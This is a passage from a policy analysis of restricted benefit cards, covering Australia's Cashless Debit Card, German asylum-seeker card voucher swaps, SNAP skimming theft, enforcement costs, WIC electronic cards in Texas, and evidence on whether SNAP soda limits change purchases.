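Moskos and Isherwood (2021) interviewed cardholders and local organizations in all three trial areas for the Adelaide evaluation. Interviews like these can reveal workarounds that payment data would miss, but they cannot show how much money went through them. The exploitation continued after the card ended. In a later University of Adelaide survey, described in HR Career's *Scrapped card users surveyed*, most former users welcomed the card's abolition, but many reported problems since then, including financial coercion.

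### Voucher swaps in Germany

Activists in Germany have organized, and openly advertise, a way around a spending limit on asylum seekers' benefits. Since 2024, local authorities have been able to pay these benefits onto a card that typically allows only €50 a month in cash withdrawals. Cardholders cannot use it at flea markets or in shops without card readers, as Kirschner reported in *Card exchange initiative for refugees in the district of Tübingen well received* (2026).

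The swap takes three steps:

1. An asylum seeker uses the card to buy a €50 voucher from a supermarket or drugstore chain. Flüchtlingsrat Thüringen's *Informationen rund um Bezahlkarte sowie Unterstützungsmöglichkeiten vor Ort*, a refugee council's guide, names Rewe, Aldi, dm and Rossmann.
2. She takes the voucher to an exchange point, where volunteers give her €50 in cash.
3. A supporter buys the voucher for €50 and does his own shopping with it.

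In a leaflet, the Bayerischer Flüchtlingsrat (2024), the refugee council in Bavaria, promises an exchange of vouchers for cash at face value and limits each person to one voucher. Someone who withdraws the permitted €50 and swaps one €50 voucher therefore has €100 in cash.

A SNAP recipient selling the same amount of food might lose a third of its value or more. The German vouchers sell at full value because the organizers have removed most of the causes of a discount. Volunteers find the buyers, and the Thuringian guide lists addresses and opening hours, so neither side has to search. The voucher is worth as much as cash to a supporter who shops at Aldi anyway. Most importantly, the supporters want to help and do not ask for a profit. The scheme depends on their goodwill, so it can swap only as many vouchers as they are willing to buy.

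The Bavarian state government's *Aktuelle Fakten zur Bayerischen Bezahlkarte für Asylbewerberinnen und Asylbewerber*, a fact sheet on the card, describes the swaps as attempts at circumvention and notes that the interior ministry knows about them. The state can hardly block the card at supermarkets. It could ask the chains to refuse to sell vouchers to customers paying with the card, but they would then have to check which items each customer was buying. Even then, asylum seekers could do supporters' shopping with the card and be repaid in cash.

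The swaps have spread to several states. At a hackers' congress, the campaign Nein zur Bezahlkarte ran a workshop called *How to Gutscheintausch?* that taught people how to open new exchange points. The organizers' materials describe how the exchange works but don't give the share of cardholders who use it.

### How thieves drain benefit cards

A stolen SNAP balance still buys only food, so thieves get around the limit by buying food that resells easily.

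Hager reports that on October 19, 2022, four people bought 3,960 cans of Red Bull and 720 cans of Monster Energy at a store in San Diego. They paid the $10,747.05 bill with 25 cards that looked like hotel keys, each loaded with a stranger's SNAP account. Victims as far away as New York and Florida then called the store to ask where their benefits had gone. The group, part of a Romanian criminal syndicate, bought at least $305,000 of energy drinks that fall and resold them online or to smaller stores. Sullivan, in *Thanksgiving was stolen from this mom; a taxpayer hacking scandal was revealed*, describes another case, in which the Justice Department arrested 17 people over $2.4 million in stolen benefits, some of which had been spent on bulk purchases of infant formula.

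Several states no longer let people buy energy drinks with SNAP benefits, but this does little to stop thieves, because they can copy a card in Texas and spend the balance in California, where the drinks are still allowed.

The thefts are possible because most EBT cards still have a magnetic stripe and no chip. A stripe holds the same account data every time someone swipes it, so anyone who copies the data has a working card. GAO's *SNAP EBT Card Security* (2025) explains the usual method:

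1. A thief fits a small reader, called a skimmer, onto a store's payment terminal. It copies the account number and PIN of everyone who swipes a card.
2. He writes each account number onto the stripe of a blank card.
3. He waits for the state to load the next month's benefits, then spends them before the recipient does.

A chip produces a new code for each payment, so a copied code is useless for the next one. Banks adopted chips years ago, partly because card networks made stores liable for fraud if their terminals could not read the chips. SNAP had no technical standard for chip cards until August 2024.

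Recipients also have less protection than bank customers. Federal rules limit what a debit card user can lose to an unauthorized payment, but Congress exempted benefit cards from those rules in 1996. The federal government paid to replace stolen benefits for a little over two years and stopped covering new thefts after December 20, 2024. *How SNAP Theft Happens* (Garibay and Hager, 2026) describes a mother in Beaumont, Texas, whose card failed at the checkout in August 2026, a day after she received $530. Her account showed purchases in Illinois, Minnesota and California, and the state told her it could not replace the money.

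### How much thieves take

Most of the recent estimates rely on Propel, a company whose app lets recipients check their balances. Propel (2026) published an estimate, and Hager used Propel's data to produce another for ProPublica. Route Fifty's *Agriculture focuses on SNAP fraud* (2025) gives an earlier Propel figure, and NPR's *Trump administration pushes for food assistance card upgrade to fight fraud* (2026) gives a lower projection by USDA's inspector general.

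| Amount | Period | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $320 million | October 2022 to December 20, 2024 | Stolen SNAP benefits that states replaced | GAO |
| $349 million | First half of 2025 | Mostly food benefits, with some cash benefits | Route Fifty |
| $470 million | 2025 | SNAP benefits of about 990,000 households | Hager |
| $607 million | 2025 | Households with any benefits on an EBT card | Propel |
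| $233 million | Between 2025 and 2026 | Projected SNAP theft | NPR |

GAO's figure is too low for its period because it counts only approved claims and a household could file no more than two a year. Propel identifies stores where unusually many users report purchases they do not recognize, and counts every purchase there during the spike in reports as theft. It then scales up the total to account for households that do not use its app and states that do not share store names. This method counts some legitimate purchases as theft and misses thefts that nobody reports. Cash benefits may explain part of the gap between $470 million and $607 million, but neither source reconciles the two figures.

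Thieves took an estimated $470 million, about half a percent of SNAP benefits. Hager contrasts this with the $64 million in confirmed fraud by recipients. This is fair as an argument about priorities, but it compares an estimate of all theft with only the recipient fraud that states caught.

Propel also surveyed 8,164 of its users in February 2026, and 18 percent said they had lost benefits to theft in the past year. If respondents were typical of SNAP households, that would be about four million households, roughly four times Hager's count. Victims were probably more likely to answer, so the survey is more useful for describing thefts than for counting them. Of the victims, 57 percent said the latest theft happened on the day their benefits arrived, and 53 percent said the thief spent the money in another state.

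These patterns suggest some simple defenses. Many states let recipients lock their cards between purchases or block out-of-state sales, but 54 percent of the respondents who had not locked their cards did not know they could. GAO describes a planned pilot in which states would block out-of-state and online purchases unless the recipient chose to allow them. This would protect recipients who don't know they can block these purchases, but it could also leave a traveler unable to buy food, and thieves could respond by using the cards in the recipient's home state.

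Chip cards should do more to prevent theft. In October 2026, USDA proposed requiring them in every state, and NPR reports that the department expects the change to prevent at least $1.5 billion of theft over ten years. That averages at least $150 million a year, about a third of Hager's figure for 2025. California, the first state to issue chip cards, offers some early evidence. In Propel's survey, 19 percent of Californians reported a theft in the past year, but only 8 percent reported one since getting a chip card. The comparison is biased in favor of chip cards because California began issuing them in 2025 and many respondents had held theirs for less than a year. Some stores could not yet read the chip, and customers who have to swipe are still exposed to skimmers.

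## What enforcement costs and who pays

The agency that limits what benefits can buy often pays only part of the cost of enforcement. The government pays its own staff and usually a card operator, such as Indue in Australia. The operator's fees are part of the government's spending, so adding the two would count the same money twice. Sellers pay for new software and training, and they lose sales. Recipients lose time, face higher prices and sometimes lose the benefit altogether.

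### Australia's cost per participant

Critics of the Cashless Debit Card often said that it cost about A$10,000 per person, which fits the budget of the first trial. The Department of Social Services' *FOI Request No. 16/17-140*, a reply to a freedom of information request, gives a maximum cost of A$18.9 million for Ceduna and the East Kimberley from July 2015 to April 2017. With roughly 1,900 cardholders, that is about A$10,000 each.

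But the total includes one-time work. Indue's contract to build the IT system was worth A$2.9 million and the evaluation contract A$1.6 million, both including sales tax. Without these two items, net of tax, the total is about A$14.9 million, or A$7,800 per person. Some of that also paid for preparation, since the period began eight months before the first cards were used. The A$10,000 figure is therefore a fair average for a small trial, but it greatly overstates what the later program cost to run.

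| Program and period | Spending | People | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, July 2015 to April 2017 | A$18.9 million at most | About 1,900 | A$10,000 for the whole trial |
| First four regions, 2015–16 to 2019–20 | A$68.3 million | About 20,200 | A$3,379 |
| Whole card program, 2022 | A$36.5 million a year | 16,616 | A$2,200 a year |
| All compulsory income management, 2026–27 | A$52.9 million in expected savings | About 30,500 | A$1,730 a year |

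The second row comes from the Centre for International Economics' *Cost-benefit analysis of the Cashless Debit* (2021), which the department commissioned. Dividing its total cost by its cost per participant gives about 20,200 people, but only about 13,000 were using the card in June 2020. The count must therefore cover several years, and A$3,379 is probably closer to the cost of a year or so on the card than of all five years.

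Against that cost, the Centre estimated benefits of A$540 per participant, mostly from less alcohol misuse. The estimate relies on cardholders' reports of their own drinking, and the Centre could not separate the card's effect from that of other local programs. But the benefits would have to be more than six times as large to cover the costs.

This analysis came after Parliament had already made the card an ongoing program in 2020. In June 2022, the auditor-general found that the government had extended and expanded the card without an effective cost-benefit analysis, according to InDaily Queensland's *It costs $36.5 million a year but there’s no proof cashless welfare* (2022). The annual cost in the third row comes from the same article. ANAO later noted that an earlier audit could not establish whether the card was cheaper than the older form of income management.

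The last row uses a costing from the Parliamentary Budget Office's *2025 Election Commitments Report* (2025). The Australian Greens had proposed ending all compulsory income management, including the programs that continued after the Cashless Debit Card ended, and keeping only a voluntary version. The office expected this to save A$117.8 million by mid-2029. The first year would cost A$50.6 million, because the government would have to inform participants, renegotiate the operator's contract and change its IT systems. After that, the change would save more than A$50 million a year.

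The cost per person works out as follows:

1. In early 2024, ANAO counted 19,559 people on the older BasicsCard program and 10,941 on the newer program, a total of 30,500.
2. For 2026–27, the Parliamentary Budget Office expected to save A$41.3 million in departmental costs and A$11.6 million in payments to the card operator.
3. Dividing each amount by 30,500 gives A$1,354 for the departments and A$380 for the operator, or A$1,734 in all.

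This assumes that the number of participants stays at its 2024 level and that all of them are required to be on the program, though about 4 percent of those on the newer program had volunteered. If more people chose to stay, the same savings would be divided among fewer departures, so the cost per person would be higher. The savings also exclude local support services, which the government would continue to fund. A$1,734 is therefore better read as the yearly cost per person that the government could avoid than as the full cost of restricting one person's money.

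The departments account for 78 percent of the cost. Most of the money goes on officials who deal with the people using the card, and running the card itself costs less. The Parliamentary Budget Office also assumed that departmental costs per participant would rise by 5 percent a year while the operator's fell by 1.2 percent, in line with the trend from 2017–18 to 2020–21. Staffing was also the main expense for the Department of Social Services in the older program, which cost about A$73 million a year, mainly because staff handled participants individually and managed agreements with each merchant.

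Australian recipients also bore costs, but the Centre for International Economics could estimate few of them in dollars. It considered the inconvenience of having less cash almost negligible per person. It found evidence of mental distress and loss of autonomy but left them out because it found no reliable way to value them.

### What the SNAP limits cost stores

Stores pay for most of the checking under the new SNAP limits. FMI, which represents the food industry, and two trade groups for convenience stores and independent grocers estimated the cost at $1.6 billion at first and $759 million a year afterward (*Study cautions SNAP purchase restrictions could cost retailers $1.6 billion to implement*, FMI, 2025).

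| Type of store | Up-front cost | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Convenience stores | $1.0 billion | $378.6 million |
| Supermarkets | $305.1 million | $281.4 million |
| Supercenters | $215.5 million | $81.1 million |
| Small-format groceries | $11.8 million | $18.0 million |

The money would pay for software, changes to tills, shelf labels and the labor of sorting products. The up-front cost equals 1.9 percent of food retailers' net income in 2024, which the industry as a whole could absorb. But convenience stores would bear almost two-thirds of it, though they take only 5 percent of SNAP benefits. If the estimate covers all of the roughly 117,000 authorized convenience stores, each would pay about $8,500 up front and $3,200 a year afterward. The yearly cost would be about 8 percent of convenience stores' SNAP sales, compared with about half a percent for supermarkets and supercenters.

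The groups based the estimate on a 2025 survey of their own members (FRAC 2025), and Badger Metrics prepared the analysis, according to Chain Drug Review's *Retailers warn SNAP restrictions threaten consumer access*. Store owners know their own tills better than outside researchers do, but they were predicting costs before any limit had taken effect, and they knew that the groups surveying them wanted USDA to allow more time. The convenience stores' association, NACS, goes further in *SNAP Restriction Waivers*, opposing the limits outright and asking USDA to delay them. The estimate is therefore more useful for comparing types of store than as a total. A survey of what stores spent in the first states to impose limits would be much better evidence.

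Stores may also lose sales. FoodNavigator's *Food assistance bans pose $830M risk to soda, candy and energy drink sales* (2026) cites Numerator, a market research company, for the $830 million estimate. If that is a yearly figure, it comes to about $170 a week for each authorized store in the 23 states with approved limits. Stores would keep part of that money if recipients switch to cheaper or different products, as Numerator expects.

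Salon (2026) repeats a much larger claim from the trade groups' analysis, that individual stores would probably lose thousands of dollars in revenue a week. This cannot be true of a typical convenience store, which takes in less than $800 a week in SNAP benefits, but it might be true of a very large supermarket.

If these costs were unbearable, stores would leave SNAP. Frisvold and Lozano-Rojas counted the authorized stores before and after the first ten states introduced their limits:

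| States | June 2025 | June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten states with limits in force by then | 59,860 | 55,213 | –7.8 percent |
| 13 states with limits approved for later | 43,265 | 40,302 | –6.8 percent |
| All other states | 147,272 | 134,822 | –8.5 percent |

The number of stores fell everywhere, slightly more in the states that had not sought limits than in the ten that had introduced them. An analysis of store counts taken every six months from June 2022, adjusted for each state's population, found no statistically significant effect of the limits.

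That is good evidence against a sudden exodus, but the limits had been in force for six months at most. Given the 90-day grace period and the two-violation rule, few stores could have been expelled by June. Owners who have already paid for new software have little reason to leave right away, and are more likely to drop out when their authorization comes up for renewal or their till needs replacing. Later departures will be harder to explain because a stricter stocking rule, which took effect in November 2026, raises costs for small stores in every state.

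### How WIC cards changed stores in Texas

The best evidence on how sellers respond to a stricter check comes from WIC. *Is the Cure Worse than the Disease?* (Meckel 2020) examines what happened when Texas replaced paper vouchers with cards.

A WIC participant gets two dozen eggs whatever the store charges for them, so she has no reason to compare prices. Under the paper system, the cashier wrote the price of each food on her voucher, and the store mailed the voucher to the state for payment. A store could charge cash customers $2.00 for a dozen eggs and bill the state $2.40. This was against the rules, but USDA estimated that 9.3 percent of WIC stores, and 19.7 percent of small ones, overcharged this way in fiscal 2009.

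Texas had trouble stopping stores from overcharging on food vouchers. To catch a store, an investigator had to buy food with a marked voucher, note the store's ordinary prices, and compare them with what the store later claimed. The state investigated only 7.7 percent of the stores it had flagged as high-risk. A store caught overcharging generally had to repay only the difference.

With the card, stores could no longer charge benefit customers more than others, because the till sets the price when the cashier scans an item, before the customer shows how she will pay. Investigations led to a penalty for overcharging in 13.0 percent of cases that ended before a county switched to cards and 3.4 percent of those that ended afterward. Some of the later cases probably concerned conduct from before the switch, so the true fall may have been larger.

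Texas introduced the cards in different counties at different times between June 2005 and March 2009, so Meckel could compare counties that had just switched with counties that had not. This comparison separates the effect of the cards from statewide trends such as the recession. She combined the state's records of WIC stores with shoppers' records of prices and nearly two million birth certificates, on which mothers reported whether they had received WIC food while pregnant.

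| Change after the switch to cards | Independent stores | Chain stores |
|---|---|---|
| Number of stores accepting WIC | –10.7 percent | –0.8 percent, not significant |
| Prices of WIC foods for other shoppers | +6.4 percent | +0.1 percent, not significant |

Some independent stores left WIC because it had become less profitable. To take part, a store had to stock at least 13.5 gallons of milk, six dozen eggs and other foods that sell slowly in some poor neighborhoods. Overcharging had helped to pay for this stock. Chain stores in poorer areas were also more likely than other chain stores to leave after the switch.

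The cost of new equipment does not explain well why stores left when the cards arrived. More than 80 percent of WIC stores already had suitable tills, and Texas paid for new ones, with three years of maintenance, where stores needed them. Meckel also found that pharmacies, and stores that served mainly WIC customers, generally did not leave. The state paid both groups specially regulated rates, so they had little chance to overcharge.

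The independent stores that stayed in WIC had to choose a single price. Before the switch, an owner could charge WIC more for eggs while keeping them at $2.00 for cash customers, who might shop elsewhere. Afterward, the owner had an incentive to set a price between the two. At the average increase of 6.4 percent, the $2.00 eggs would cost everyone about $2.13. Taxpayers stopped paying the inflated WIC price, but part of the saving came from higher prices for shoppers who had never used the program.

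WIC enrollment fell by 5.2 percent among pregnant women and by 7.9 percent among the poorest mothers, though the second estimate is less certain. These are large effects for the number of stores involved. Independent stores made up about a fifth of all WIC stores, so losing a tenth of them removed only about 2 percent of the total. The store losses could explain the whole fall only if those stores had served more than twice their share of participants and every one of those women had given up WIC instead of going to another store.

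Meckel considers this plausible because the stores were in poor areas with few alternatives. A later study of California by Meckel, Rossin-Slater and Uniat offers some support, finding that access to small WIC stores raised enrollment among first-time and foreign-born mothers. Still, other difficulties with the new cards could explain some of the fall in Texas. The result also may not apply everywhere, since the nationwide study *Unanticipated Effects of Electronic Benefits Transfer on WIC Stores and Redemptions* found that the cards' effect on stores varied by state.

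To judge whether the reform was worth it, Meckel then compared the government's savings with the higher prices other shoppers paid and the benefits families no longer received. The savings included the avoided economic cost of raising taxes, which she put at 30 cents per dollar. She calculated that the reform did more harm than good if a dollar of WIC benefits for an additional household was worth more than 33 cents to society. Using other researchers' estimates of the gains from healthier babies, she estimated that it was worth $5.82.

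That value is an average, and the women who dropped out may have had less to gain than most. But they would have to gain less than a seventeenth of the average for the reform to break even. The conclusion is fairly robust if the cards caused the fall in enrollment.

Mississippi used to hand out WIC food from its own warehouses, so no store had to check the goods. In *The Trade-offs of Privatizing Benefit Distribution*, Bhardwaj, Meckel and Shin (2025) found that moving to ordinary stores cut the state's cost per participant by 32 percent but reduced participation by 12 to 14 percent, apparently because shopping became more of a burden for recipients.

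### Health cards: a shared list and separate receipts

For FSA and HRA cards, private organizations bear most of the cost. SIGIS maintains the product list, stores pay for the systems that apply it, and employers pay administrators to review receipts. Employees spend their own time finding and sending those receipts. HSA owners handle their own receipts.

A shared list saves a lot of duplicated work. SIGIS can review a new bandage once on behalf of every store that uses its list. NACS says that most states that limit SNAP purchases have not published a usable list, and that more than 650,000 food and drink products need checking. Competing chains therefore classify the same lemonade separately and may reach different answers. If each state published a list of product codes, as it already does for WIC, it would take on some of the cost but probably reduce the total.

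Each receipt describes a different purchase, so nobody can share the work of reviewing them in the same way, and the cost rises with the number of claims.

### When a stricter check is worth the cost

If an administrator earning $30 an hour spends ten minutes on the receipt for a $15 splint, the review costs $5. At a 30 percent tax rate, the government loses $4.50 when an employee spends $15 on something ineligible, so reviewing all such receipts would cost more than it saved even if every purchase broke the rules. An invalid claim for a $1,000 exercise bike would lose the government $300, so reviewing those claims at $5 each covers its cost if at least one in 60 is invalid.

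The administrator cannot ignore small claims, because employees would soon notice. Reviewing a random sample would keep some risk of being caught, at a fraction of the cost of reviewing them all.

Much of the cost to stores is fixed, so it is larger relative to sales at small stores. By the trade groups' figures, a typical convenience store would spend $3,200 a year enforcing the SNAP limits on about $41,000 of SNAP sales. If barred goods such as soda and candy would otherwise make up less than about 8 percent of those sales, the store would spend more on refusing them than its customers would have spent on buying them with SNAP. At a supermarket, enforcement would cost only about half a percent of SNAP sales, and barred goods almost certainly make up more than that.

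If limits in every state would cost $759 million a year, that is about $34 a year for each of the 22.6 million households on SNAP in fiscal 2025. Frisvold and Lozano-Rojas estimate that the limits reduced soda purchases by about 24 ounces, or two cans, per household per month. The cost is therefore roughly $1.40 per can avoided, not counting the up-front cost or any change in purchases of candy and other drinks. Whether that is worth paying depends on how much each can would have harmed the person who drank it.

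Strict enforcement does the most harm when it drives out honest use along with misuse. Suppose overcharging stores redeem $10 of every $100 in WIC benefits and add 20 percent to their prices. Ending the overcharging saves taxpayers about $1.70. If 5 percent of participants then leave, the government saves about another $5, but families lose that much food, which the program exists to provide.

A strict check is more worthwhile when the till already has the information needed, when one list serves many stores, or when a single bad purchase costs a lot. It may also be worth more than the money it recovers because, as Meckel points out, even small-scale fraud can turn voters against a program. She suggests keeping the cards rather than going back to paper vouchers, and paying stores in poorly served areas to stay, either with a higher rate for WIC food or with a lump sum for something like a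 new refrigerator.

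## Testing whether the limits change what people buy

A program can reliably block benefit payments for cola without changing what people buy, because shoppers can still pay with their own money. Even a shopper who leaves the cola on the shelf may drink lemonade at home and be no healthier. Blocked payments, changed purchases and improved lives therefore each need separate evidence. The best evidence on purchases comes from SNAP's new soda limits, while the Australian evaluations tried to measure the effect on people's lives.

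### Why a soda limit might change nothing

The average SNAP household received $353 a month in benefits in 2024 and spent about $505 a month on groceries, according to two sets of federal data that Allcott and colleagues compare. It paid the remaining $152 or so with its own money. If $20 of the total goes on soda, the household can pay for the soda out of the $152 and use its benefits for bread and chicken. A ban on buying soda with benefits then changes how the household pays, but the household can still afford the same basket.

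*How Are SNAP Benefits Spent?* (Hastings and Shapiro 2018) sets out the general argument formally. A household with cash income *y*, benefits *b* and food spending *f* has *y* − max(0, *f* − *b*) left for everything else. If *f* is larger than *b*, this equals *y* + *b* − *f*, which is what the household would have left if the benefit had come as cash. With $1,000 of income and the average figures above, both formulas give $848. A soda limit doesn't change this amount as long as the household spends more than $353 on food other than soda.

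The argument applies only to inframarginal households, and estimates of their share vary. An older estimate was 84 percent of SNAP households, and the share in Hastings and Shapiro's own data was 94 percent. In 2025, Frisvold and Lozano-Rojas could classify only 48 percent as inframarginal. They point out that SNAP benefits rose by about 20 percent in October 2021, which would have reduced the share. They also had to use the average benefit for each household size because they did not know what each household received.

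Experts disagreed widely about what the limits would do. Before releasing their results, Allcott and colleagues asked 336 researchers in economics and public health to predict the effect on purchases of the barred drinks. About half expected a fall of 5 percent or less, including 29 percent who expected none, while 12 percent expected a fall of at least 25 percent.

### The rival prediction from mental accounting

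The argument for no effect assumes that people treat a dollar on a benefit card like a dollar in a bank account. In mental accounting, people treat money differently depending on its source or label, even when it is interchangeable. A mother may think of her EBT card as grocery money and her wages as money for rent and gas. Once the card stops covering soda, she has to buy it with money set aside for something else, and she may decide not to.

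Hastings and Shapiro tested whether SNAP recipients think this way, using the purchase records of nearly half a million regular customers of a large grocery chain from 2006 to 2012. They looked at how food spending changed when households joined SNAP, when they left it, and when Congress raised benefits. In all three cases, an extra dollar of benefits raised food spending by 50 to 60 cents. In the months after joining, for example, a household spent about $110 a month more on eligible food.

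The researchers used changes in gasoline prices to see what the same households did with cash. When gas became more expensive, households had less cash for everything else, but they hardly cut their food spending. An extra dollar of cash raised food spending by 10 cents at most. Benefits raised food spending more than cash did even among households that had spent more on food than their benefit before they joined SNAP, although the two should have been equivalent for them.

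Shoppers' use of discounts also fits mental accounting. After joining SNAP, households used fewer coupons and bought fewer store brands, but only for goods that SNAP covers. They were apparently less careful with grocery money than with their other money.

These data all come from one chain, so a household that moved its shopping there after joining SNAP would appear to have increased its food spending. Hastings and Shapiro found little relationship between joining SNAP and where people shopped, so such moves are unlikely to explain most of the effect. Earlier studies gave less consistent results. One study of the early food stamp program estimated that a dollar of benefits raised food spending by 16 to 32 cents, and could not rule out that cash had the same effect.

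Barring one product may not reduce purchases of it, even if benefits raise food spending more than cash does. The new state limits let researchers test directly whether it does.

### Purchases after the first ten limits

Allcott and colleagues followed 15,261 SNAP households from January 2025 to June 2026. The households belonged to a market research panel and uploaded receipts showing what they bought and whether they used an EBT card. Of these, 3,291 lived in the ten states whose limits began between January 1 and April 20, 2026.

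The researchers compared the change in purchases of the barred drinks in the ten states with the change in the other states, much as Meckel had compared counties in Texas. This method, called difference-in-differences, would give a wrong answer if purchases in the ten states had been about to fall anyway, but purchases in both groups had moved in parallel during the previous year. The researchers published their main method and planned comparisons before they could see any data from after the limits began, so they could not pick the version that gave the most striking result.

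They found that SNAP households bought 12.4 percent less of the barred drinks from stores. With the margin of error, the drop is between about 10 and 14 percent, and other reasonable calculations gave drops of 10.4 to 13.6 percent. The drop began as soon as the limits did and comes to about 34 cans per person per year.

The receipts also show which shopping trips changed:

| Barred drinks, fluid ounces per person per day | 2025 average | Change due to the limits |
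|---|---|---|
| On receipts where an EBT card paid for at least part of the basket | 2.9 | –1.3 |
| On all other receipts | 6.0 | +0.2 |
| Total | 8.9 | –1.1 |

Barred drinks on EBT receipts fell by 44 percent, and households made up for little of that fall on trips where they did not use the card. Because the drinks did not disappear from EBT receipts entirely, many households evidently paid cash for soda in the same basket as their SNAP groceries. The data record only one payment method for each receipt, so they do not show how households paid for the soda itself.

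To estimate roughly how common switching was, suppose benefits paid for all 2.9 ounces in the first row before the limits and for none of them afterward. Households would then have switched to their own money, as standard theory predicts, for 1.8 of those ounces (about 60 percent) and stopped buying the other 1.1 (about 40 percent). The true split could be different because households may already have been paying cash for some drinks in mixed baskets, and some stores may have kept accepting benefits for the drinks.

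### Lemonade instead of cola

Barring only some sugary drinks weakened the effect on sugar. In states that still let SNAP pay for fruit drinks, households bought 5.9 percent more fruit drinks and juice. This added 1.7 calories per person per day, while purchases of the barred drinks fell by 4.6 calories. Together with a small rise in other eligible drinks, the increase replaced up to 39 percent of the calories households had cut. A state that wants to reduce sugar therefore has good reason to bar all sugary drinks, even though they are hard to define.

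The evidence on other substitutes is less precise. Households did not buy noticeably more soda at fast-food restaurants, but the panel does not cover vending machines or full-service restaurants. Where candy remained eligible, the researchers estimated that it replaced 40 percent of the lost calories, but the increase was not statistically significant, and the margin of error includes both zero and 100 percent. Purchases of other sugary snacks appeared to fall by a similar amount, which the researchers suspect is a fluke.

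Across all ten states, calories from the barred drinks fell by 5.6 per person per day, or 0.6 percent of the roughly 935 calories of groceries in the data. An effect this small on total calories is very hard to detect, and the study could not establish whether total calories fell.

### A second study with different shoppers

Frisvold and Lozano-Rojas studied the same ten states with a different panel and statistical model. They followed 5,073 households from July 2025 to June 2026, including 1,151 in the ten states. All the households had reported receiving SNAP in the second half of 2025. The study focused on soda, the only drink that all ten states barred.

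Soda purchases fell by 13 percent, almost the same as in the other study. The fall appeared in the month a limit began and was about the same size for the next two months, the longest period for which all ten states could be compared. Households did not buy significantly more bottled water, and their total spending on food and drink did not change. Energy drink purchases seemed to fall, but this result is weaker because the groups being compared already had different trends before the limits began.

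The study also tested other explanations. The price households paid for soda fell slightly, so higher prices were not the cause. The researchers repeated the analysis as if the limits had begun in October 2025, when many changes to SNAP took effect, and found no significant fall in soda purchases. When they kept only households that reported receiving SNAP in both years, the estimated fall nearly doubled, from 24 to 47 ounces a month. That test excluded more than half the sample, mostly because people had not answered the later surveys, so the larger figure is less reliable. But it suggests that the size of the effect is less certain than the close agreement between the two studies implies.

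The studies found similar percentage declines but different numbers of cans. Frisvold and Lozano-Rojas found a fall of 24 ounces a month, which is about 24 cans a year for a household of three, or eight per person. Allcott and colleagues found a fall of 34 per person, though they counted more kinds of drinks. The smaller figure is probably too low, because households in that panel spent about $33 a month on soda for a recorded 174 ounces, or $2.29 a can. Some multipacks may have been recorded as single cans. This should not affect the percentage much if it happened equally in every state, but it does affect the cost per can avoided. With Allcott and colleagues' volumes, the trade groups' estimate of stores' yearly costs comes to about 53 cents per can avoided, not $1.40.

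### Who cut back, and why

Standard theory allows for some fall in purchases, because households that are not inframarginal cannot simply switch to paying with cash. If these households were only 16 percent of SNAP households and bought as much soda as everyone else, they would have had to cut their purchases by 78 percent to produce the average fall of 12.4 percent, which is hard to believe. But if they were 52 percent, as Frisvold and Lozano-Rojas's measure suggests, a cut of 24 percent would be enough. The best test is therefore whether households that spend plenty of cash on groceries also cut back.

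Both studies found that the limits changed what people bought. Frisvold and Lozano-Rojas ranked households by their spending on unrestricted food and drink relative to the average benefit for their size. The top quarter, who could most easily have switched to paying for soda with other money, bought 18.5 percent less of it. Allcott and colleagues divided households by the share of their groceries they bought with an EBT card. Those below the median, who paid for most of their groceries in other ways, bought 7.0 percent less of the barred drinks. Standard theory predicts almost no change for either group.

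The studies seem to disagree about which households cut back most. In Allcott and colleagues' data, households that relied more heavily on the card cut their purchases by 17.3 percent, more than twice as much as the others. In Frisvold and Lozano-Rojas's data, the quarter of households least able to switch had a smaller fall in ounces bought, and that fall was not statistically significant.

Part of the explanation may be that the two studies measured different things. Frisvold and Lozano-Rojas did not know each household's actual benefit, so their ranking depends heavily on how much a household spends, and households that spend more have more soda to give up. Their groups were also small, with fewer than 300 households in the ten states if the quarters were evenly spread. Allcott and colleagues observed card use and had a larger sample, so their pattern deserves more weight. But that pattern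 doesn't show why people cut back. A household that relies on its card may have a larger mental grocery account, or it may have less cash to switch to.

Mental accounting is still the most likely explanation, though one of Allcott and colleagues' tests doesn't support it. They asked recipients how much more they would spend on food with an extra $100 of SNAP or an extra $100 of cash. If mental accounting were the explanation, those who said they would spend more from SNAP than from cash should have reacted more strongly to the limits. But they cut back by 10.0 percent and the others by 13.3 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

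Recipients' views of soda's health risks did not change, so the limits also did not work by teaching people that soda is unhealthy. Some shoppers may leave the soda behind to avoid a refusal or a second payment at the till. The purchase data do not show how much of the effect comes from this and how much from mental accounting. The difference matters when designing a limit, because an online store that splits the payment automatically would remove the awkwardness but not the mental account.

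### Two randomized trials

Before 2026, researchers could not test a limit within SNAP, so they created their own benefit programs. A review by Healthy Eating Research (2025), a nutrition policy research program, described the results as mixed, but the two main trials had quite similar results for purchases. Both provided much less evidence that diets improved.

Harnack, Oakes and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of Subsidies and Prohibitions on Nutrition in a Food Benefit Program*, recruited 279 low-income adults around Minneapolis and St. Paul who were not receiving SNAP. For 12 weeks, each got a debit card loaded with about as much as SNAP would have paid. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group could not use the card to buy sugary drinks, candy or sweet baked goods, another earned a 30 percent bonus on fruit and vegetables, a third had both the ban and the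 bonus, and a control group had neither. The researchers relied on receipts that participants sent in every week to enforce the ban, since it was not enforced at the till, and could cut off anyone who repeatedly broke the rules.

In several telephone interviews, participants described what they had eaten. Those with only the ban reduced their calorie intake compared with the control group, but the researchers found no other significant improvement in their diets. Those with both the ban and the bonus improved more, with fewer calories from sugar and fat and a higher score for overall diet quality. However, the researchers made 128 comparisons, and none of the 20 significant results would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests.

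In *Financial incentives and purchase restrictions in a food benefit program*, French, Rydell and colleagues (2017) analyzed the receipts from the same trial and found a much clearer effect. Spending on sugary drinks fell by $1.40 a week in the group with only the ban and rose by $1.50 in the control group.

The second trial, reported in *Effects of Inclusion of Food Purchase Restrictions and Incentives* (Harnack, Oakes and colleagues, 2023), enrolled adult-child pairs and ran for 20 weeks. The table compares the groups that had only the ban with the control groups.

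| | First trial, 2013–2015 | Second trial, 2018–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly spending on sugary drinks, control group | $4.50 | $4.44 |
| Weekly spending on sugary drinks, with the ban | $2.30 | $2.66 |
| Difference | –49 percent | –40 percent |
| Effect on diet | Fewer calories, no significant change in overall quality | No difference in any nutrition measure |

The two trials found similar effects on spending, three to four times as large as the effect of the state limits. Allcott and colleagues contrast no significant effect in the first trial with a 40 percent fall in the second, but the first result measures what participants said they drank and the second measures what they spent.

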